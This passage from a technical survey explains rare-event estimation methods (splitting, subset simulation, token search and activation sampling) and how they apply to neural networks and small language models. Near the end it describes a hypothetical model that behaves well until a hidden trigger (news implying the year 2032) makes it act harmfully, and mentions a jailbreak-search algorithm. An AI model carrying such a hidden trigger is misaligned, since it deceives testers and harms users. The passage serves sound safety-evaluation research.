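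The proof depends on how the algorithm treats ties. The algorithm must remove every run whose highest score is at or below the level, even if there are more than k of them, and multiply the estimate by the fraction of runs that remain. A copy must branch from the first point where its parent's score is strictly above the level. If all the runs are tied, none survives and the estimate is zero.

Bréhier and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on a random walk with a downward drift, for which the correct version gave a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A version that always removed exactly one run, even when several tied, averaged 1.4 × 10⁻¹² over six million repetitions, roughly 85 times too low. A version that also let copies start from states exactly at the level averaged half the correct value.

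If the algorithm counts only the runs that pass the last level, the theorem also requires every run in which the event occurs to pass that level. In the earlier variant with bad and coded tokens, a score that counts only bad tokens breaks this condition, and the estimate converges to half the true probability.

### The twenty-token example

With one level for each count of bad tokens from 4 to 12, the product formula has nine factors. The table lists each level's contribution to N times the relative variance. The "ideal" column assumes independent draws from the right conditional distribution. The last column gives the many-particle limit for fixed effort as it would actually run, with each copy continuing from the position where its parent reached the level.

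| Bad tokens needed | Conditional probability | Ideal contribution | Contribution with real continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.133 | 6.5 | 339 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 2.1 | 180 |
| 6 | 0.261 | 2.8 | 227 |
| 7 | 0.212 | 3.7 | 223 |
| 8 | 0.174 | 4.7 | 174 |
| 9 | 0.144 | 5.9 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.119 | 7.4 | 56 |
| 11 | 0.099 | 9.1 | 25 |
| 12 | 0.082 | 11.2 | 11 |
| Total | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ (product) | 53 | 1,344 |

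The ideal relative variance is about 53/N, so 10% relative error takes about 5,300 particles at each of nine levels. A continuous score would lower the variance to about 16.7/N, where 16.7 is −ln p. The bad-token count does worse because it produces ties. No level fits between 11 and 12 bad tokens, so 92% of the runs that reach 11 are tied there and fail together. Adding levels at 1, 2 and 3 lowers the 53 only to 50, and no finer spacing is possible. Ties also limit the last-particle algorithm. With 1,000 particles, about 122 start with no bad tokens, and the algorithm has to remove them all at once.

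Removing tied particles one at a time, as if they were not tied, can make the estimate far too high. If each replacement comes from strictly above the level and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, then with many particles a true factor of p_k becomes exp(−(1 − p_k)). Over levels 1 to 12, the estimate settles near 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 5,000 times too high. Estimates can evidently be too high or too low, depending on the process and the shortcut.

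The last column of the table is far worse than the ideal one because the score ignores how many tokens are left. A response whose fourth bad token comes at position 4 has a 6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of reaching twelve bad tokens. If the fourth comes at position 12, all eight remaining tokens must be bad, and the chance is 10⁻⁸. If it comes after position 12, the event is impossible, yet this is true of 81% of the runs that reach the first level, and fixed effort is as likely to copy them as any others. Responses with four bad tokens among the first six account for 55% of the event's probability, but a population of 1,000 ordinary runs contains only about one of them.

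Automatic methods often build this sort of score. Dengler and colleagues describe a common one that counts the minimum number of steps from the current state to the target, which in this example is 12 minus the number of bad tokens. For events with a deadline, they also propose stopping any run that can no longer reach the target in time. Here that rule reduces the total from 1,344 to about 490, and adding levels at 1, 2 and 3 lowers it to about 220. Even 1,344 is far below the 1.7 × 10⁷ of plain sampling, though each particle now attempts up to nine levels. The importance-sampling proposal with bad-token probability 0.6 needed only 3.9, but someone had to know which tokens to make more likely.

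### The ideal score

The best score for a state is the probability of reaching the event from it. For a partial response, this is the prefix value, the probability that the response will end in the event if the model continues it normally. If all the runs at a level have the same prefix value, it makes no difference which of them the algorithm copies, and the only remaining error comes from estimating the fraction of runs that reach the next level.

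Cérou and colleagues make this precise for the last-particle algorithm with real continuations. As N grows, N times the relative variance tends to

−ln p + (2/p²) ∫ V(u) u du, with u running from p to 1.

Here u is the share of ordinary runs that reach a given level, and V(u) is the variance of the probability of going on to the event, taken across runs that arrive at that level. The integral is zero when the score is the ideal score or any increasing function of it. Otherwise it adds to −ln p, the minimum for any choice of score. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds a similar irreducible term for multilevel splitting in general.

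The theorem assumes continuous paths and, in its worked-out case, a smooth score, so it doesn't cover text. It also applies only in the limit of many particles. For finite N, Cérou and colleagues bound the mean squared error by 6/N. At N = 1,000 this allows a root-mean-square error of 0.08, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a probability of 10⁻⁹.

Gupta and Juneja give an exact formula for the variance of the fixed splitting estimate when the copying happens at set times. The variance is a sum with one term for each step of the process. Each term is the average variance of the change that step makes in the probability of the final outcome, divided by the number of particles simulated through the step. Copying is therefore most useful just before the steps that decide the outcome, and copies made after those steps don't reduce the variance.

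The ideal score is unknown because its value at the start of the run is p, the probability being estimated. But a rough approximation may rank prefixes well enough to be useful, even if it is inaccurate as a probability.

Even with the ideal score, a single token can cause a large jump, because a token with probability P can multiply the prefix value by as much as 1/P. If a response turns harmful through one token of probability 10⁻⁶, with no warning in the text before it, all the earlier prefixes score about the same, and one factor in the product is still 10⁻⁶. With a judge that only marks finished responses yes or no, there are no intermediate levels, so splitting is identical to plain sampling. When a fixed input determines the output, there is no run to restart, so a method has to move between levels by altering the input, as subset simulation does with Markov chains.

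### What a poor score does to the estimate

A poor score is most harmful when the event can happen in more than one way. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that moves at random between two wells through an upper or a lower channel. At one temperature, the probability of crossing before falling back was about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and the upper channel accounted for roughly three quarters of it. They ran the algorithm six million times, with 100 particles each time, and compared several scores.

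When the score was the distance from the starting well, about half the successful runs of the algorithm used only the upper channel and half used only the lower, and the average estimate was 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹. When the score was horizontal position, 99% of successful runs used only the lower channel, and their estimates averaged 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. The algorithm had usually discarded the particles heading for the upper channel before they got through. In about one successful run in 2,500, those particles survived and replaced all the others, and the estimates from these runs averaged 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about two thousand times the true probability.

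Both scores give an unbiased estimator, but with horizontal position, the 100 largest of the six million estimates supplied about three quarters of the average. Anyone who ran the algorithm a few hundred times would probably get similar results at less than a third of the true value, with a narrow confidence interval around them. Researchers call this "apparent bias".

Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several different scores until the confidence intervals overlap. At a lower temperature, where the crossing is even rarer, six million repetitions were not enough to make the intervals overlap.

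## Subset simulation: reaching the event with Markov chains

In static problems, there is only a random input x and a single score S(x), so splitting has no run to restart. For example, an engineer may draw a random vector of loads and material strengths and compute the stress on a building. A language model that answers random prompts at temperature 0 is another case.

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and used it to estimate how often an earthquake would push a five-storey building past its limits. The method keeps the levels and product formula of splitting, but it gets new samples above a level by randomly changing the samples already there.

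### From one level to the next

Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, set out Au and Beck's algorithm as follows:

1. Draw N independent inputs from the real distribution and score them.
2. Set the level at the score that the best fraction p₀ of them reach, usually 10%. These inputs are the seeds.
3. From each seed, run a Markov chain that never drops below the level, until it has 1/p₀ states including the seed. This brings the population back to N.
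4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches the event's threshold.
5. Multiply together one factor of p₀ for each intermediate level and the fraction of the last population that lies in the event.

The chain must preserve the real distribution restricted to inputs above the level. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is a general way to build such a chain. From the current state x, the algorithm draws a random candidate x′, for instance by adding a small random step. If x′ is below the level, the chain stays at x. Otherwise, it moves to x′ with probability min(1, P(x′)/P(x)). Whenever the chain stays, x counts again as a sample.

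When proposed steps from x to x′ and back are equally likely, the probability flowing from x to x′ is proportional to P(x) × min(1, P(x′)/P(x)), which equals min(P(x), P(x′)). The same amount flows back, so no state gains or loses probability overall. Markov chains usually need a warm-up period before their states follow the intended distribution. Here the seeds already follow it, so every state can be used.

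Engineers usually transform their inputs so that each coordinate is an independent standard normal variable. Ordinary Metropolis–Hastings then becomes very inefficient when there are many coordinates. Suppose it proposes a candidate by adding a standard normal step to each coordinate of the current state x. In 100 dimensions, the squared length of x is typically about 100 and that of the candidate about 200, so the candidate is far less probable. Even before checking whether the candidate reaches the level, the average chance of acceptance is 70% in one dimension, 14% in ten and about two in a million in a hundred. Shorter steps raise the acceptance rate, but successive states are then nearly identical.

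Au and Beck solved this by proposing a new value for each coordinate and accepting or rejecting it separately, then checking the whole vector against the level once. With the same step size, about 70% of the coordinates change, however many there are. The coordinates can be tested separately because they are independent, so their joint probability density is the product of their individual densities.

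### The error of the estimate

Samples from the same chain resemble one another, so they carry less information than independent ones. The usual approximation is

(relative error)² ≈ Σ (1 − p₀)(1 + γ)/(N p₀), summed over the levels, with

γ = 2 Σ (1 − kp₀) ρ(k), summed from k = 1 to 1/p₀ − 1.

Here ρ(k) is the correlation between whether a sample reaches the next level and whether the sample k steps later in the same chain does. The effective sample size at a level is N/(1 + γ) (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022, *Branching Subset Simulation*). With p₀ = 0.1, γ is 0 when the samples are independent. If the chains never move, γ is 9 and the effective sample size is N/10, the number of seeds.

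For p = 10⁻⁹, with nine levels at p₀ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the relative error is 28% if all samples are independent. It rises to 47% if γ = 2 at every level after the first. The first level uses plain sampling, so its samples are not correlated. Subset simulation takes 8,200 evaluations of the score, whereas plain sampling would need about 4.4 billion draws for the same 47% error.

Papaioannou and colleagues warn that this formula usually underestimates the error. It ignores correlation between chains, even though many seeds descend from the same earlier sample, and it treats the levels as independent. The estimate also has a bias of order 1/N, partly because samples from one level are the seeds for the next, but Papaioannou and colleagues consider this bias negligible compared with the random error.

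Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, objects that the argument for ignoring the bias relies on the limit as N goes to infinity and gives no explicit bound for any finite N. He adds that the bias could build up over the levels. He also ran the method 500 times on a textbook example and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, while their logarithms were close to normal, so confidence intervals should be computed on the logarithmic scale. With a relative error of 47%, the usual interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate would stretch almost to zero.

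A more serious problem is that chains may not explore every part of the region above a level. A chain with only ten states will rarely cross a gap between separate parts, so a part that contains no seeds usually goes unsampled for the rest of the run.

### Breitung's counterexamples

Breitung constructed cases in which the early levels lead away from most of the event. The simplest has two standard normal inputs and, with the sign changed so that higher scores are closer to the event, the score S = max(S₁, S₂), where

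S₁ = x₁ − 4 if x₁ > 3.5, and 0.1x₁ − 0.85 otherwise,

S₂ = 0.1x₂ − 0.5 if x₂ > 2, and x₂ − 2.3 otherwise.

The event is S ≥ 0, meaning that x₁ is at least 4 or x₂ is at least 5. Its probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of that comes from x₁. However, S₂ rises steeply near the origin, where the first samples are, while S₁ rises steeply only beyond 3.5. Nearly all of the best-scoring 1% of inputs therefore have x₂ above 2.33, and only about one in a hundred has a large enough x₁ to lead to the main part of the event. With 500 samples per level and p₀ = 0.1, there are 50 seeds at this stage, so the expected number with a large enough x₁ is about one half. A run with no such seeds reaches the event only through x₂ ≥ 5 and gives an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundred times too low.

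Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran this case 100 times with those settings. In 77 runs, no samples reached the main part of the event, and the other 23 runs tended to overestimate its probability. The average estimate, 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, was fairly close to the reference probability, but hardly any individual estimate was. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) repeated the experiment 10,000 times with 500 samples per level and p₀ = 0.2. Their average was within about 1% of the reference probability, but a single run was typically off by a factor of nearly 80. With 4,000 samples per level, it was still off by a factor of 5. This is the same "apparent bias" that Bréhier and colleagues found in splitting.

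Subset simulation can easily reach the same event with a different score. With max(x₁ − 4, x₂ − 5), about 90% or more of the samples at every level are on the path to x₁ ≥ 4. Breitung stresses that many scores can describe one event and that the estimate may depend on which one the analyst picks, even though the true probability doesn't.

In another of his examples, the event is |x₁x₂| ≥ 15, which has four equally probable parts in different directions. Only nine of 50 runs found all four. Breitung expected this to make the estimates too low, but Kanjilal and Bect's results on a nearly identical problem suggest otherwise. Standard subset simulation did not underestimate the total probability there, because samples in the parts it found made up for the parts it lost. Such a run can estimate the probability well while missing some of the ways the system fails.

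Researchers have proposed several repairs. In one, Kanjilal and Bect divide the space into cones around the origin and give each cone its own levels, so that fast progress in one direction can't eliminate the samples in another. On Breitung's first example with 500 samples per level, a well-chosen division cut the typical error from a factor of nearly 80 to a factor of about 3. A division that left the main part of the event in the same cone as half of the smaller part brought no improvement. The method therefore works best when the user already knows roughly where the failures are.

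Kinnear and DiazDelaO try to find the separate parts automatically. They score the midpoint between pairs of samples. If the midpoint scores lower than both samples, the two probably lie on different hills with a valley between them. The algorithm uses these comparisons to divide the space, then runs subset simulation separately in each part. Their *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) uses the midpoint test to steer new chains away from hills that earlier chains have found, then fits an importance-sampling distribution to the results. The paper also discusses a harder example of Breitung's, in which a valley separates the origin from the most probable part of the event. Almost no initial samples have an uphill path to that part, so even the average of many standard runs may be badly wrong.

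None of these repairs guarantees that a run has found every important part of the event. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a manual page for a statistical software library, states that the method can fail to converge to the true probability in some counterexamples, and recommends that analysts use whatever they know about the system. In 2017, Breitung advised using subset simulation only where another method can confirm the result.

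### Image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied this approach, under the name adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They estimated how often a small random change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong label. The input distribution was uniform over all changes of at most ε to each pixel. The score was the largest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the original label, so the event was a score of zero or more.

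Subset simulation suits this case because the score varies continuously with the pixels and a chain can change every pixel slightly. Webb and colleagues kept the best 10% of samples at each level and typically used 10,000 particles. Each particle then took up to 1,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps per level, or 2,000 in the harder cases, and they adjusted the step size to keep the acceptance rate near 23%.

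The first test of the method used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier work had specified 500 properties for this network, and formal verification had proved that 172 of them could be violated and the other 328 could not. The method estimated a positive probability of violation for all 172 and zero for all 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws found no violations for eight of the properties with the rarest violations. A typical run of the method took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

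The two methods agreed closely wherever plain sampling gave a reliable probability, which for this network meant only probabilities above about 10⁻⁶·⁵. For the rarest violations, formal verification confirms that the event is possible but doesn't give its probability. In a later experiment on handwritten digits, Webb and colleagues estimated probabilities down to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and treated anything smaller as zero. No independent estimate exists for probabilities anywhere near that small.

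They compared the methods on larger problems, using 5 × 10⁹ plain samples for classifiers of digits and small colour photographs, and 5 × 10⁶ for a network with about two million parameters. The estimates again agreed wherever the event was common enough for plain sampling and the chains were long enough. The photographs, which have about four times as many inputs as the digits, needed more steps for similarly accurate estimates.

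Each level takes far more runs of the network than there are particles. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 steps each, it takes ten million. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁶·⁵ takes at least 60 million runs, and the same number of plain samples would produce about 19 hits, for a relative error of 23%. Subset simulation has a large advantage over plain sampling only for much rarer events. Ten million runs per level take little compute for a small classifier, but a lot for a large language model.

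Webb and colleagues also found that keeping a larger share of the particles at each level biased the estimates for rarer events, although in theory it should reduce their variance. The theory assumes perfect sampling at every level, which Markov chains only approximate in practice.

### Discrete inputs

Webb and colleagues relied on small continuous moves, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, which are impossible with tokens because no token lies halfway between two others. Replacing even a single word can completely change a model's output. Two prompts also have no midpoint to test for a valley, and the score has no derivative with respect to the choice of a token. The 70% acceptance rate of the component-wise method doesn't carry over either, because tokens are not Gaussian coordinates.

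Subset simulation can work without any of these things, as long as it has a random move that preserves the distribution above the current level. Zdravko Botev and Dirk Kroese used this freedom to extend splitting to counting and combinatorial optimisation, where the variables are discrete. Papaioannou and colleagues regard this "generalized splitting" as subset simulation under another name. Gibbs sampling is a suitable move for discrete variables. It picks one position and redraws its value from its distribution given all the others, allowing only values that keep the score at or above the level.

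In the twenty-token example, subset simulation with Gibbs sampling removes the main weakness of splitting. Gibbs sampling can change any position in a complete response, so it doesn't matter how late the bad tokens appear. With independent samples at each level, N times the relative variance would be the ideal 53 instead of 1,344.

The chains move slowly, however, which adds correlation. At the level of 11 bad tokens, 92% of the responses that reach the level have exactly 11, and none of these can lose one without falling below it. A move changes such a response only if it picks one of the nine good tokens and turns it bad, which has a probability of 9/20 × 0.1, or 4.5%. A chain of ten states therefore has about a two-thirds chance of never leaving its seed. Running more steps between recorded samples reduces the correlation, but when a language model supplies the score, each new candidate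 requires another run of the model.

Redrawing a token is simple when the tokens are independent, as in Wu and Hilton's input distributions. In a response generated by a language model, changing an early token alters the probabilities of all later tokens, so the model has to recompute them to find the correct distribution for the redraw.

Discrete moves still need a score, which a yes-or-no judge doesn't supply. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with one based on embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from its input.

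## Rare inputs to small language models: token search against activation sampling

A method for random prompts can either search among the discrete tokens, guided by the model's gradients, or sample the continuous activations that prompts produce inside the model. Wu and Hilton tested both on a benchmark they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and token search performed better. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and prompts and found that activation sampling performed better.

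### The benchmark

The models are three small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers. Prompts come from eight distributions of independent tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, Python tokens ending with a colon, or capitals and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". The event occurs when the model's next token at temperature 0 is a particular target, such as "tree". A prompt that causes this is called a trigger.

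For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and counted how often the model ranked each token highest. Each set of counts gave reference probabilities for all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, although the two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens on hexadecimal prompts. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many plain samples, even a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ gets an estimate of zero 52% of the time.

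The reference values are themselves uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 2³² prompts yield only 4.3 hits on average, so the relative error is about 48%. It falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. In Parulekar and Liu's breakdown, about 22% of the targets have fewer than 20 reference hits. For one of these targets, an estimate 1.5 times the reference value may well be correct, but this noise can't explain errors of a factor of ten or more.

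The event is also artificial, because a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the benchmark from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work, acknowledges this.

### Searching among tokens

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives every position in the prompt its own altered token probabilities. It gets them from a derivative, although a token is a discrete choice. A model receives each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. No real prompt has anything in between, but the target's logit is still a smooth function of these numbers. Its gradient gives a linear estimate of how the logit would change with any other token at that position, for the whole vocabulary at once. The method then works as follows:

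1. Take the original distribution as the first proposal.
2. Draw prompts from the current proposal and compute the gradient of the target's logit for each.
3. Average the gradients to get a score sᵢ(x) for each token x at each position i.
4. Set the new proposal to qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T), where pᵢ is the original distribution at that position and T is a temperature for the search.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and compute the usual importance-sampling estimate from the prompts drawn.

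The result is a table of separate token probabilities, like the one in the cross-entropy method. The search uses gradients to fill in the table, so it can start before it has found a trigger. But the table can't represent dependence between tokens. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. With 16 equally likely hexadecimal characters, the average gradient favours none of them, so the proposal doesn't change. If random error shifts both positions towards "a", the proposal concentrates on one of the 16 matching pairs, and a typical estimate is about a sixteenth of the true value.

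Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt. Its proposal is

q(x) = p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z,

where M_t(x) is the target's logit on prompt x and Z is the average of exp(M_t/T) over ordinary prompts. This is exponential tilting with the logit as the score and θ = 1/T. A sampler can't draw from this distribution one token at a time, so Wu and Hilton use a random walk over prompts:

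1. Choose a random position in the current prompt x.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit there and draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that should raise the logit. Call the new prompt x′.
3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, q(x′)φ(x | x′)/[q(x)φ(x′ | x)]), where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise stay at x.
4. After a warm-up period, record whether each prompt is a trigger, and weight it by p(x)/q(x).

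Step 2 is adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts. Step 3 corrects for errors in the gradient, so a misleading gradient slows the walk but doesn't change its long-run distribution.

The constant Z cancels in step 3, but the final estimate depends on it because the importance weight is Z exp(−M_t(x)/T). At a low temperature, Z depends mainly on rare prompts with very high logits, so estimating it becomes a rare-event problem itself. A high logit for the target also doesn't guarantee a trigger, since another token's logit may be higher.

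Estimates from both searches should approach the true probability given enough runs. But on the benchmark, the searches often found no triggers for the rarest tokens and returned estimates of zero.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't have to find a trigger. It uses the activation vector just before the unembedding, the last linear step, which turns activations into logits:

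1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activation vectors.
2. Whiten them, which means changing to coordinates that each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another.
3. In these coordinates, find the shortest vector that makes the model output the target. If activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the most probable activation in the event.
4. Split every recorded activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
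5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that make the target's logit the largest.

With n = 2¹⁶ there are 2³² combinations, the same as the number of prompts used to compute the reference values, so the smallest positive estimate is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a fixed b, the target beats each other token when a satisfies a linear inequality, so the values of a for which it beats every other token form an interval. QLD sorts the a values and can then easily count those in the interval without checking each combination.

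In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) says the idea came from a failed attempt to model the logits with a normal distribution, whose tails didn't match the real ones. The benchmark includes a baseline of this kind, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit. It did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

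QLD's weak point is step 5, which treats a and b as independent even though whitening has only made them uncorrelated. Suppose a is large and positive on 0.05% of prompts, large and negative on another 0.05%, and near zero on the rest. Suppose b has the same distribution, and the event requires both to be large and positive. QLD's estimate is then 0.0005², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If a and b are never large on the same prompt, their correlation is zero and so is the true probability. If they are always large on the same prompts, with independent signs, their correlation is still zero, but the true probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times QLD's estimate.

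More data can't remove such an error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD more samples, its accuracy levelled off. On the benchmark, its estimates are mostly too high, and Parulekar and Liu found the error largest for the rarest tokens.

### The first ranking and its reversal

In Wu and Hilton's results, both token searches outperformed QLD, which outperformed the normal-curve baseline. ITGIS was the best method on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that a linear approximation describes larger models less well and that interactions between tokens matter more there. Three models with at most four layers are weak evidence for a trend, though the explanation fits how the two methods work.

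The ranking depends on how the benchmark handles estimates of zero. The original scoring rule gives them an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a curve of the form axᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c using the reference probabilities, and b turns every zero into a plausible small number. Someone who needs an estimate in practice has no reference probabilities to fit the curve with.

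Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with a rule that gives estimates of zero a large but finite penalty. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had wrongly rejected some valid solutions in the search for the shortest vector. QLD then had a better average score than either token search at all three model sizes. The token searches' scores improved sharply when the penalty was reduced, which suggests that estimates of zero were their main problem. ITGIS still beat QLD on one of the eight distributions in the one- and two-layer models. Which token search scored better again depended on model size. ITGIS was ahead with one layer, the two were nearly level with two, and MHIS was ahead with four.

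### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method of their own, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Webb and colleagues had moved particles through images by changing pixels slightly. GA-AMLS does much the same with a language model's last activation vector, which is also continuous:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts, record the last-layer activations and whiten them.
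2. Choose 2,000 of these as the starting particles.
3. Score each particle by the target's logit minus the largest logit of any other token. The event is a score of zero or more.
4. Run subset simulation with these particles and this score, giving each particle 900 random moves at every level.

The moves in step 4 must preserve a probability distribution, but the real distribution of activations has no known formula. Parulekar and Liu substitute a simple distribution, the prior π. Under π, the whitened coordinates are independent, and each follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with much heavier tails than the normal.

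A Metropolis-adjusted Langevin move proposes

u′ = u + h∇ln π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where u is the current activation, h the step size and ξ a vector of standard normal noise. With this prior, the gradient in each coordinate is −6u/(5 + u²), which pulls the particle back towards ordinary activations, though only weakly once it is far out. The usual Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects the move. Nothing in the formula points towards the target token, so progress comes only from the rising level.

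The moves need only the model's last normalisation step and the unembedding, so GA-AMLS does not have to rerun the whole model after step 1. It avoids the zero estimates of token search. Its estimates are closer to the reference values on average than QLD's, but they scatter more widely from token to token.

Parulekar and Liu measured the scatter by running both methods five times on each of 264 targets, including 24 added because GA-AMLS had badly underestimated their probabilities. Within a given model and distribution, the standard deviation of the error across tokens was between 0.7 and 3.1 powers of ten for GA-AMLS and between 0.6 and 1.8 for QLD. A typical deviation from the method's average was therefore a factor of 5 to more than 1,000 for GA-AMLS and 4 to about 60 for QLD.

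Repeating the calculation does not reveal these errors, because differences between runs on the same token made up at most 1.2% of the variance. Someone who ran GA-AMLS five times on one token would usually get five similar answers, even if all of them were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Whether GA-AMLS or QLD scores better overall depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised roughly equally, GA-AMLS had its clearest advantage on the rarest tokens. QLD did better in the two- and four-layer models for targets with at least 2,000 reference hits (probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷).

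GA-AMLS also needs a lot of compute. With 2,000 particles and 900 moves each, every level takes 1.8 million proposals. One estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as with QLD and three to seven times as long as with the token searches. GA-AMLS also uses about 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS, so it is unclear how many zeros a search with the same resources would have returned.

Plain sampling is more competitive than one might expect, because a single run gives estimates for every token in the vocabulary, whereas GA-AMLS needs a separate run for each target. By Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, GA-AMLS estimates for 256 tokens take about half as much arithmetic as the 2³² plain samples behind the reference values. GA-AMLS's advantage grows quickly for rarer events. Going from a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² adds a third to the number of levels it needs but multiplies the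 number of plain samples needed by a thousand.

### What the splitting guarantee covers

Let f(x) be the whitened activation that prompt x produces, and S the score. The benchmark asks for

p_D = Pr[S(f(x)) ≥ 0], with x drawn from the prompt distribution D.

After the first level, the particles in GA-AMLS follow the prior, so the method is really aimed at

p_π = Pr[S(u) ≥ 0], with u drawn from π.

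With perfect sampling at each level, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of p_π, the event's probability under the distribution π that the moves preserve. Unbiasedness does not constrain the ratio of p_π to p_D, and no theorem bounds it.

The published procedure differs slightly from this because its particles start as real activations. The first factor in the product therefore describes real prompts, while the later factors describe the prior. With many particles and perfect moves, the product approaches p_π × P_D(S ≥ l₁)/P_π(S ≥ l₁), where l₁ is the first level, D is the distribution of activations from real prompts, and π is the prior. This ratio corrects the prior at the first level, where ordinary samples are plentiful, but not in the tail.

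The choice of prior matters most in the tail. A standard normal coordinate exceeds 6 with probability about 10⁻⁹, while a Student-t coordinate with 5 degrees of freedom and the same scale parameter does so with probability about 10⁻³. A sample of 65,536 activations is too small to show how the distribution behaves at probabilities near 10⁻⁹, so estimates there have to rely on extrapolation from the prior.

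Parulekar and Liu showed the effect by changing the prior while keeping the language model fixed. They took 12 target tokens for hexadecimal prompts and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. There were none with 3 degrees of freedom, one with 5, six with 10, and eleven with a normal prior. The choice of prior made little difference on two other distributions. With 5 degrees of freedom, letting the coordinates have extreme values together removed the one failure on the hexadecimal prompts, but one token is too little evidence to establish that this is a better prior.

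Poor mixing seems to be a smaller problem. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu display, the scores became uncorrelated within about 9 to 13 moves, far fewer than the 900 available, and acceptance rates were near their target even in runs whose final estimates were far too low. Longer chains would have made the estimates more precise, but they would still have estimated the wrong quantity.

Parulekar and Liu chose the prior by testing candidates on tokens with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, which are large enough to check by plain sampling. Developers could do the same for a real system, but a prior that works at 10⁻⁴ may still fail at 10⁻⁹.

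A prior with the right tails could still include activations that no prompt produces. The finitely many prompts of a given length yield finitely many activation vectors, whereas π spreads probability over the whole space. If the event's region contains none of the real vectors, p_D is zero and p_π is positive. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend checking the estimates against real inputs. QLD has the same problem, since its recombined activations may not correspond to any prompt.

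### Triggers that no search can find

The Alignment Research Center has a more basic reason for looking beyond token search, which is that a model may have triggers that are practically impossible to find. Its standard example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that quickly turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, but nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output. A search would find no such input and give a probability estimate of zero, while treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

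Splitting fails here too, even with a score that looks ideal. If the event is an output of 256 zero bits and the score is the number of leading zeros, each level is half as likely as the one before. But any change to the input produces an unrelated hash, so only about one altered input in 10¹² has at least 40 leading zeros. At that level the chains almost never move, and finding a new sample takes as many hash evaluations as it does with plain sampling.

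Hilton gives a less artificial example, in which a model behaves well until it infers from the news articles in its prompt that the year is 2032. Testers would have to write convincing articles from 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them. Hilton proposes randomising the details that testers can't know, such as the president's name, and looking for the parts of the model that check each detail. If an estimator can detect that harmful behaviour follows when all the checks pass together, it can estimate the probability of that behaviour without convincing articles.

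The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar calculation. If a harmful action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs, multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰. No search could confirm that figure, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that the features are independent.

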